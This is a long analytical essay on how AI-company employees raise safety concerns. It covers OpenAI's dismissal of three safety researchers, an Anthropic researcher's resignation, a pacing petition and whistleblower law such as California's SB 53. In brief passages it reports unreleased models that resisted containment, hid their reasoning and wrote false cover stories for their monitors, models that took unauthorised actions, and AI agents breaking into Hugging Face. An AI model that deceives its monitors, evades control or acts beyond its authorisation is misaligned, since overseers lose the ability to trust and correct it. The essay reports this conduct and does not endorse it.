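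This would be a strong defence if directors had approved what he sent to outsiders, but the letter doesn't claim they did. A director can support an agreement between companies without knowing which documents a researcher is using to negotiate it. The letter also doesn't name the directors or say whether they sat on the board of the company or of the foundation that controls it. The directors could easily confirm or correct his account.

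Wang's case concerns an executive's email and has little to do with outside groups. She says OpenAI told her that she had accessed the executive's inbox. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She says the executive's messages appeared alongside her own and she opened a sensitive one by accident, then told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. OpenAI could easily check most of this if the executive and IT have records of what she told them.

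The three also deny giving *The Information* the story, published on September 1, that Astra used a design that made it harder to monitor. They say they don't know who did, and that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. The article may well have made negotiations harder, but someone alarmed by a less monitorable model could also want the public to know about it, which weakens their argument about motive.

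### The rumour about a board-level memo

The letter mentions "allegations about a shared board-level memo". The researchers respond that OpenAI never raised the subject with them, so they had no chance to answer what they believe is "a mistaken assumption". They don't say who wrote the memo, what it was about, or who allegedly shared it with whom.

The rumour could mean that an employee had sent a memo to the directors, as Leopold Aschenbrenner says he did in 2023. Punishing that would be retaliation for contacting the board. It could also mean that someone had shared a confidential paper written for directors with people who weren't supposed to see it. Most companies would treat that as a serious breach, whatever the paper was about. The phrase "board-level" fits the second reading slightly better, but it is too vague to be conclusive. Unless OpenAI or the researchers explain it, the rumour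 is not evidence that anyone lost a job for contacting the board.

### What does OpenAI say they did?

In its first statement, on October 1, OpenAI said that an investigation had confirmed the mishandling of sensitive information "outside established company procedures". After the letter appeared, the company repeated the charge, saying it had conducted a "thorough investigation" and found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including a number of violations, but gave no specifics.

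OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about "raising safety concerns or speaking out", and said it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, which amounts to accusing them of leaving something important out of their letter. It also said it was "deeply sad" about the outcome and praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas.

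Some of what the researchers had left out became public two weeks later. On October 22 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to EconoTimes' summary of the report, the staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted app that OpenAI considered unapproved for this purpose. The company said using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal, which also relied on the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that OpenAI suspected the three of passing Greenblatt details of its internal model designs. The three deny breaking any rules.

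The letter doesn't mention Signal or Greenblatt, so OpenAI was right that it gave an incomplete picture. But disappearing messages don't show that anyone sent secrets, since people who work on security and safety often use them as a precaution. If the conversations are gone, it may be impossible for either side to prove whether the researchers revealed a model design.

OpenAI also had reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal reported that police had arrested a Saudi engineer at the company weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a meeting room that executives used. A company in that position would probably have enforced its information rules more strictly even if its safety researchers had never criticised it.

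### What is agreed, disputed and undisclosed

| Question | The three researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI end their employment over how they handled information? | They say OpenAI gave them reasons of this kind | Yes | Agreed as the stated reason |
| Did they break its rules? | No; they followed the norms of the time | Yes; they broke clear policies | Disputed |
| Did contact with METR cost Korbak his job? | Yes, by his account of what OpenAI told him | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | Disputed |
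| Was safety advocacy the real reason? | Balesni believes so | No | Disputed |
| What information did they mishandle, and who received it? | They describe only the email Wang opened | It has not said publicly | Undisclosed |
| Who leaked the Astra story? | Not them | It has not publicly named anyone | Undisclosed |
| Did directors know what Balesni was sharing? | They knew of the work | It has not said publicly | Undisclosed |
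| Does keeping models monitorable need a commitment from the whole industry? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |

The first dispute may be narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI could have had a clear rule against discussing confidential work on unapproved apps but no clear rule about what its contact person could tell METR during an emergency investigation. Korbak could then have acted properly with METR while someone else broke the rule about apps. Both sides mostly write about the three as a group, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI had an equally good case against each of them.

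The news reports also differ about METR. The Straits Times' AFP article of October 2 states that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. But the passages it quotes from OpenAI don't mention such an organisation, and a week later Forlini wrote that the company had not linked the dismissals to METR. If Korbak remembers his meeting correctly, OpenAI privately gave him a reason that it was unwilling to repeat in public.

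### Did the directors, the staff or a court respond?

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), published the day after the letter, quotes only the company's response. EconoTimes' account, from two weeks later, also mentions no reply from the committee or any director. Directors may have answered privately, and lawyers usually advise them not to comment on a dismissal that could end up in court. But without a public reply, other employees couldn't tell whether the committee had read the letter.

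The committee may not have been the obvious place to complain about the dismissals themselves. Misconduct cases that reach OpenAI's directors go to the Audit Committee, which the researchers did not write to. They argued that the dismissals were a safety problem because frightened researchers would stop reporting risks and working with outside experts.

The letter makes three requests:

1. OpenAI should keep the promise Sam Altman made on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw.
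2. OpenAI should preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models and avoid developments that reduce it further.
3. OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and should set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI's public statement addressed parts of the letter. The company agreed that monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, itself included, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with four of them, including METR. The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. The letter deserves little credit for the agreements, since OpenAI had promised them before it dismissed the researchers and, a day after they published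 the letter, said the contracts were nearly complete. Publicity may have made it harder for OpenAI to back out.

The third request matters most to other employees, and OpenAI's answer to it was the weakest. The company said it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, but in the passages reporters quoted, it didn't explain what a researcher may tell an outside evaluator. Under a strict rule, employees would at least know what they could safely share. If the rule is unclear, a cautious researcher may withhold everything, including a warning the evaluator needs.

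Forlini described continuing "conversation and controversy" among OpenAI's staff, but did not say how many people were on each side. Wang urged her former colleagues to "take a stand" and warned that others could be next. ABC News and EconoTimes report nothing like the 2023 petition in which most of the company demanded Altman's return. Public silence is hard to interpret, because employees could have stayed quiet either because they believed OpenAI's account or because they were afraid to dispute it.

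Neither account mentions a lawsuit, and the letter doesn't threaten one or accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. The researchers could still sue later. People often talk to lawyers for months before filing a claim, so the absence of one in October is weak evidence of how strong it would be.

### Why publish a letter to the board?

The researchers could have written to the committee privately. Balesni already knew some of the directors, and the letter refers to "this email thread", so its recipients apparently also received it by email. A private message would have been enough to ask the directors for better rules, but it would not have changed what other people were hearing.

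OpenAI's accusation had been in the newspapers for a week. The researchers wrote that people inside the company were passing around "various versions of events", including the rumour about the memo. The three no longer worked there, so they could not answer in its internal channels. They asked the recipients to share the letter widely with staff, but publishing it ensured that colleagues could read it even if the recipients refused. Publishing it also let future employers, and the outside researchers they had worked with, see their side.

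To restore the researchers' reputations, even an attentive and fully independent committee would have had to make a public statement or tell OpenAI to correct its own. Employees who think their company has falsely accused them in public will probably answer in public, whatever they think of its directors.

Fear of retaliation could explain the timing, since the three had already lost their jobs, but it fits their earlier behaviour less well. They had criticised OpenAI under their own names in September while they still worked there, and Balesni had been talking to its directors. Until the dismissals, they seem to have believed that doing both was safe. The case is therefore better evidence of what employees might fear in future than of why these three spoke out.

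It also shows that access to directors was not enough to save Balesni's job. Perhaps the directors didn't know that OpenAI was about to dismiss him, or knew and chose not to interfere in a personnel decision. They may also have seen evidence that convinced them he had done something wrong. A colleague would draw very different lessons about whether to trust the board from each of these explanations, and the directors have not said which is right.

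### Was it retaliation?

Several facts support OpenAI's denial. Hundreds of its employees had signed the petition on pacing, so dismissing three people would have been an odd way to punish that view. The investigation reportedly began after *The Information*'s article of September 1. If it started within days, Balesni and Korbak's best-known posts came too late to have caused it. OpenAI also went ahead with outside assessments, including METR's, although METR had tested an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system that summer and reported vulnerabilities.

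Other facts make the denial harder to accept. OpenAI seems to have been looking for the source of a leak, but it hasn't publicly accused the three of leaking. By their accounts, it gave them different reasons: conversations with METR, contact with outside groups, and an email opened by mistake. An investigation that searches several people's phones and messages will often find some broken rule, so OpenAI could have had a real violation to cite even if it would have overlooked the same thing in a less troublesome employee.

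Outsiders know about three dismissals, but they don't know how many other people broke the same rules or what happened to them. That information would help show whether the dismissals were retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI found 10 employees who had used disappearing messages to discuss work with people outside the company. If it dismissed all 10, the researchers' safety views probably made little difference. If it dismissed three outspoken safety researchers and only warned the other seven, retaliation would be a much better explanation, unless the three had shared more sensitive material.

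Even a complete record might not give a simple answer to whether OpenAI punished Korbak for raising a concern. If OpenAI dismissed him because he told METR more than it wanted METR to know, it punished him for how he did his job. That would also be punishment for raising a concern if he warned METR about a danger that OpenAI was playing down. But if he gave METR a technical detail that had no bearing on safety, OpenAI could fairly say that the dismissal was about confidentiality.

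OpenAI has some good reasons not to publish its evidence. Publishing it could reveal the information OpenAI was trying to protect, expose witnesses, or harm the researchers further. These reasons would not prevent the Safety and Security Committee from reading the investigation file, interviewing the three researchers and comparing their treatment with other cases. The researchers asked for clearer rules and continued outside oversight, but not for their jobs back or for a review of the decision to dismiss them.

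## Are some concerns ones that no single board can resolve?

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed asked its directors for things that directors could grant. Many other AI employees who speak publicly want governments, rival companies or voters to act, so even a board they trust is the wrong audience. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is the clearest example, although Anthropic's directors could have dealt with parts of his complaint.

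### Why Jacob Coxon resigned

Coxon had spent three years researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. On September 8 he announced on X that he was leaving. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

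Coxon objected both to the decision and to who was making it. In a passage reproduced by Common Dreams, he called the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat). A more attentive board at Anthropic would not have resolved this objection, because it would still have been a private company's board. He hoped American developers would agree to limit their pace, and he thought the Hugging Face attack had helped bring such agreements closer.

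He also urged researchers at AI companies to "take this moment to call for different conditions" instead of continuing their work on the grounds that the technology was coming anyway. He could hardly have reached researchers at competing companies by going to one company's board.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what it would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." So he had no incident for a director to investigate. There is no sign that he wrote to Anthropic's directors first, and after four months he may not have known any of them.

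Fear of retaliation doesn't explain his choice well. Anthropic employees' equity starts to vest after six months, and he left after four, so he kept none. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, which made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing. He did still own equity in OpenAI.

One of Fortune's AI reporters complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next" (Fortune, 2026). The criticism is fair, because Coxon's most specific request was to researchers, and an ordinary reader can't sign a pacing agreement.

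### Did Coxon's warning reach Congress?

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Within three days, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind a bill. That probably overstates the post's effect, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier and Congress was already paying attention.

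Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for senators on September 16, but The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Coxon was due to testify on October 5 at a hearing held by the New York City Council. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered a package of AI safeguards.

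For someone who wants new laws, this was a quick result. A letter to Anthropic's board could at best have persuaded the company to lobby for them.

### Hubinger and Marks agreed with him and kept working

Two senior researchers publicly backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

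Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight, said he was speaking for himself, not the company. He wrote that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. If that is right, a private warning about extinction would have added little to what Anthropic's leaders already believed.

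Fear does not explain these two statements well. Both men used their own names and had jobs to lose, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. There is no sign that the company punished either of them. Lichtenberg (2026) compared Coxon's post with years of similar warnings in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and identified Hubinger's support as one difference.

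The risk to them may have been small, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already signed a public statement about the dangers of moving too fast. Hubinger's estimate was also ordinary for the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of AI. Agreeing with your chief executive that the technology is dangerous is much safer than accusing a colleague of skipping a test. The two statements show that Anthropic tolerates alarm about AI in general, but an engineer with a complaint about a particular launch would still have reason to be nervous.

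### More than 1,100 employees wrote to the government

The statement Amodei had signed, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on July 28, 2026. The AI company employees who signed it warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They explained that they were not simply asking their employers to slow down, since "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from doing so alone.

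The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this restraint allowed so many people to sign. He also quoted a post in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signatories of "softpedaling" a danger that some experts think more likely than not to destroy civilisation.

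The number of signatories grew quickly over the first few days:

| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | 1,134 | The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* |
| July 29 | 1,224 | thezvi |
| July 30 | More than 1,290 | Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* |
| August 2 | 1,324 | Willison, a software developer and blogger |

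The signatories were still a small minority of the workforce. By the first evening, an estimated 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google had signed, based on employee counts from LinkedIn. But the signatories included several of Anthropic's founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

A copy of the first day's list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. About 76% gave their names, compared with one in five of the current employees behind the Right to Warn letter in 2024. The later signatories had far less to fear, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Oddly, nearly a quarter of the signatories still hid their names.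 Some may have worried about future employers or strangers online.

Joshua Achiam also signed this letter, with some reservations about how far governments should go, even though he had complained that the Right to Warn letter damaged trust between colleagues at OpenAI. Asking a government for a policy doesn't require anyone to reveal what a colleague said in confidence.

Employees who want several companies to slow down together also have a reason to say so publicly. In a comment on the statement, Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, said that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies, and in the US and China, can see that the others want to slow down too. If 1,000 employees each tell only their own board, none of them learns that the other 999 agree. Employees of Google and OpenAI made the same point earlier in 2026, in a joint letter against pressure to loosen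 limits on military AI. They wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

### If one company slows down, does a rival take the lead?

The signatories' argument about competition is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose between racing and being careful. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the company making the choice.

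| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Racing is worth one point more than being careful, whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both were careful. A board can choose only what its own company does, but a government can change what each choice is worth. If the government imposes a two-point fine for racing, racing is worth 2 when the rival is careful and −1 when the rival races, one point less than being careful in each case.

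Events in early 2026 gave the argument some support. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and the Pentagon cut its use of them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of uses it objected to, but it didn't prevent the Pentagon from finding another supplier.

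The race that Coxon described at Anthropic also depends on the belief that the company is more responsible than its rivals and so should stay ahead of them. Staff at every developer can believe this about their own employer, and most of them must be wrong. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Outside directors should be well placed to question this because they haven't spent years competing with those rivals.

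### What directors can do without their rivals

The table also leaves out most of a board's options. Directors can order a short delay as well as a long one. A company that is three months ahead of its nearest rival can hold back a model for one month and still lead by two.

OpenAI showed in August 2026 that one company can delay a release. It slowed the launch of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Astra was publicly available by September 9. It isn't clear what part OpenAI's directors played.

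The delay was short and didn't stop development. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, before Astra was released. Coxon and the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories were mainly worried about the speed of development, so holding back a launch would have addressed only a small part of their concern.

Companies have also briefly paused training on their own. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both did so while investigating incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. But in February Anthropic had dropped a safety commitment that used to apply regardless of what its rivals did, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. I find the competitive argument convincing against a long halt by one company, but weak against a pause of several weeks.

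It is even weaker against spending more on safety. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake, and directors who approve a company's budget can do something about that. They can also check whether managers are skipping steps in the oversight process, which was his specific fear.

Directors can also have their company support regulation, or at least stop it from lobbying against rules that its own researchers want. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement and added that developers should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Boards could approve that work now. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree on, as several signatories pointed out, so some government help would probably still be needed.

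OpenAI's directors have one more option, because the company promised in its Charter to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites the pledge in its discussion of the race between developers. An employee could reasonably ask the board which rivals would qualify and how it would decide, and the directors could answer without any other company's agreement.

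### Employees who doubt that the strongest models can be released

In November 2026 Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report on concerns much closer to a board's usual work. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, it reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

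Directors can decide whether their own company releases a model, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay a release. These employees could therefore have taken a board a concern it was able to resolve. Some told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and they feared that profit would take priority. This fits distrust of the company's leaders better than the idea that a board is powerless. It isn't known whether any of them had contacted a director.

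Mills's sources were anonymous and included people outside the two companies, and she gave no estimate of how many employees shared these doubts. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, it said.

Staff at both companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A committee whose main power is to delay releases might have little say over a model the company never releases. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In August the company had described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work, and said that keeping it internal was routine research practice, according to Axios' *Anthropic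 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An employee worried about such a model would need directors to supervise how the company uses it internally.

### Are these people whistleblowers?

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in the headline of an interview in which he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. The word usually means something narrower. Since 1985, researchers have used a definition by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, in which a member of an organisation discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act.

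*Policy dissent* is an argument that a lawful and openly known course of action is wrong. "Companies should not be racing to build superintelligence" is an example. An investigation wouldn't settle that claim, whereas an investigator can find out whether a report of wrongdoing, such as "The launch team skipped a required test on Tuesday," is true. No single employer fully controls the race between companies, either.

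| Public statement | What it was mainly about | Could one board resolve it? | Whistleblowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | A race between companies towards AI that nobody can control | Only in part | Mostly policy dissent |
| Hubinger's and Marks's posts | The chance of extinction and the lack of a reliable method to prevent it | No | Policy dissent |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | A request for government tools to slow development | No | Policy advocacy that employers endorsed |
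| Employees quoted by Mills | Unreleased models that resist control, and executives who may put profit first | Largely | Possibly, where they revealed undisclosed test results |

Coxon's post comes closest to whistleblowing in its claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Directors could investigate whether executives are concealing their views. Companies that sell shares to the public must also disclose serious risks to investors, so a large enough gap between private belief and official statements could interest the SEC. But Coxon told Axios that serious leaders in the industry were already "on record" about the possibility of human extinction, so it is hard to say how much they had hidden.

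Counting Coxon and more than 1,100 petitioners as whistleblowers, when most of them had no wrongdoing to report, would suggest that AI employees routinely bypass their boards. Someone who only criticises a lawful policy may also have no legal protection as a whistleblower.

### Is open dissent a sign of a healthy company?

An employer that lets senior staff say its technology could kill everyone may simply have a healthy culture. On this view, public disagreement is normal in a field where experts disagree, and a company whose employees all sound content is more worrying. The Right to Warn signatories asked for something similar, "a culture of open criticism", The Hill reported. Anthropic had the largest share of signatories on *Pacing the Frontier*, and Hubinger and Marks seem to have felt free to agree with a departing colleague in front of millions of people.

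Others find such openness disturbing. The writer Cal Newport found the replies from Coxon's former colleagues more shocking than the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If a company's own experts think it might help cause a catastrophe, letting them say so does not make the work safer. It can even make the company look more responsible while it carries on as before.

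A company can also easily tolerate dissent that its executives agree with, so that tolerance is weak evidence of a healthy culture. Korbak had welcomed OpenAI's tolerance of his criticism only weeks before the company dismissed him, though it denies any connection. Better evidence would be an employee who publicly opposed a particular launch, kept their job, and got an answer from someone with the power to stop the launch.

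## Would better channels bring concerns back to the board?

A better hotline might help an employee who thinks a team is about to skip a safety test, but it won't help one who wants governments to slow down the whole industry. Whether it helps the first employee depends on what has kept that person away from the directors. Anonymity helps someone who fears punishment, while someone who distrusts the executives needs a way to reach the board without going through them, and someone who expects to be ignored needs a reply. California has required some of these measures since January 2026, but AI companies have published no evidence on whether they change where employees take their concerns.

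### Anonymity that an employee can check

With most hotlines, employees have to trust that their reports are anonymous. OpenAI, for instance, tells its staff that it can't see identifying metadata, but an engineer can't confirm this from a web form. The Right to Warn signatories wanted anonymity they could verify.

The simplest way to keep employees anonymous is to make sure the company never receives information that identifies them. An employee could write to a service whose code outside experts have inspected, using a personal device and a network such as Tor that hides where a connection comes from. The service would issue a random case number and passphrase, which the employee could use to read replies and answer questions without giving a name or email address.

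If reports were anonymous, directors would have no way to tell an engineer from a prankster or a competitor. In 2001, the cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman published a solution called a *ring signature*. Each employee has a secret digital key and a matching public one. The person reporting signs with their own secret key and the public keys of, say, 2,000 colleagues. Anyone can check that one member of this group signed the report, but nobody can tell which one. The employee still has to trust the software and the device, but the protection depends on published mathematics rather than the company's good behaviour.

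A ring signature hides who signed a report, but the report's contents can still identify the sender. If it describes a test that four people ran, there are only four suspects, however many keys are in the ring, and if three of them argued for the launch, only one is left. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only some employees may use the channel. The sender can leave out identifying details, but that gives an investigator less to check.

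An outside intermediary, such as a lawyer or a nonprofit, can ease this trade-off. It can confirm that the person works at the company, remove phrasing that might identify them, and pass questions back and forth. It can also combine reports. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten more Boeing employees went public after the death of Joshua Dean, a Boeing whistleblower. Each had seen safety hazards without knowing about the others, and Wilson and colleagues argue that Boeing would have found a joint complaint harder to dismiss. If an intermediary merged similar reports from three teams of four, the company would have 12 possible sources to consider and a more serious problem to explain.

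Employees can be fired for giving confidential material to an outsider, as three OpenAI researchers were in October 2026. Going to a lawyer is safer, because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act doesn't protect disclosures about a training run that is dangerous but lawful. A company could solve this by choosing an intermediary and giving staff written permission to share confidential material with it.

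### Keeping the accused out of the process

Anonymity does little for an employee who thinks the directors will never see the report. Reports have to reach directors who don't work for the company. Those directors serve part-time and can't read every complaint about pay or parking to find the one about a dangerous model, so a board committee would need a lawyer or investigator who answers to it, and a budget that the chief executive can't withhold. Such an investigator could have checked the memo that Ilya Sutskever sent to OpenAI's directors in 2023.

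A rule that excludes accused executives has to take effect before the investigation opens. The accused should not receive the complaint, choose the investigator or supervise anyone who does. It is hard to avoid that supervision when the complaint is about the chief executive, because almost everyone in compliance and legal ultimately works for the chief executive. Such a complaint has to go to someone outside management from the start.

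Exclusion doesn't make the remaining directors independent. Sutskever waited a year for a board that was less friendly with Sam Altman.

### What would count as an answer?

A deadline makes a report harder to put off only if missing the deadline has consequences. Otherwise the company can reply every month that the matter is under review. One remedy is to send overdue reports automatically to the next recipient, so that a concern compliance staff haven't settled in 30 days goes to a director.

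A useful reply to a concern states the decision, who made it and why. Most people would be satisfied with "We repeated the test and moved the launch to May." They may not be satisfied with "We read your report and disagree, because the later test covered this," but that reply still shows that someone with authority considered the evidence.

Published figures on safety concerns can reach colleagues who are still deciding whether to report, while a reply reaches only the person who reported. A hypothetical company might disclose that it received 60 safety concerns in a year, that directors saw 15 of them, and that five changed a launch or a safeguard. An engineer could learn more from these figures than from any statement about valuing openness. The company could still make its record look better by counting every closed file as "resolved", so the number of changed decisions is the better figure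 to ask for. None of the six companies that AIWI scored publishes figures like these.

### Who can use California's SB 53, and for what?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to *frontier developers*, meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only *large* frontier developers must provide an anonymous channel. These are frontier developers that, counting their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

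In January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so it probably counts as large too.

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to *covered employees*, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that this could mean a few people on a safety team or everyone who works on information security, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

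A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and cyberattacks of any size that a person directs.

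Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, which requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An engineer who reasonably believes that a launch team skipped a test the framework requires can report a breach of state law without having to estimate how many people the model might kill. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to the government or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The protection may not apply if the skipped test appears only on an internal checklist.

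### From an anonymous report to the directors

A large developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously and in good faith. It must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer doesn't have to share the report with that person.

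The quarterly rule is the most important part of SB 53 for the board channel. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes any further. SB 53 removes that discretion for the reports it covers by requiring the company to share the disclosures, not just a count of them, with directors every quarter. Directors who later claimed not to know about a reported danger would have to explain why they hadn't read the disclosures.

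But the rule has gaps. A report that arrives just after a quarterly update could take almost three months to reach the directors, and the launch may be over by then. The officers receive the same material as the directors, so an employee can't choose to tell only the independent directors. The exclusion depends on what the employee alleges, so a complaint that "the launch was rushed" could go to the executive who rushed it if the employee didn't name anyone. And the law removes the company's duty to share a report with the accused but doesn't expressly forbid sharing it.

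An employee who writes privately to a director is less certain of legal protection than one who reports through the official process. The law protects a covered employee who discloses to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't mention directors, outside evaluators such as METR, or the press. A court might well decide that directors have authority over everyone in the company, but a company could argue that a single director can't give an engineer orders.

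LawAI identifies other weaknesses. The law doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so the company's own lawyers could run the process. It doesn't expressly bar the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need "reasonable cause to believe", a stricter test, to be protected from retaliation. So an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the new law if the company punished them.

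An employee who does have a claim needs to show in court only that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. The burden belongs on the company because it holds the records, and outsiders can seldom tell why a company dismissed a critic. A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, which matters because cases can be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that federal officials took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, who died before his case was over.

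The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating SB 53's whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of the law. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters more.

### Did late amendments gut the law?

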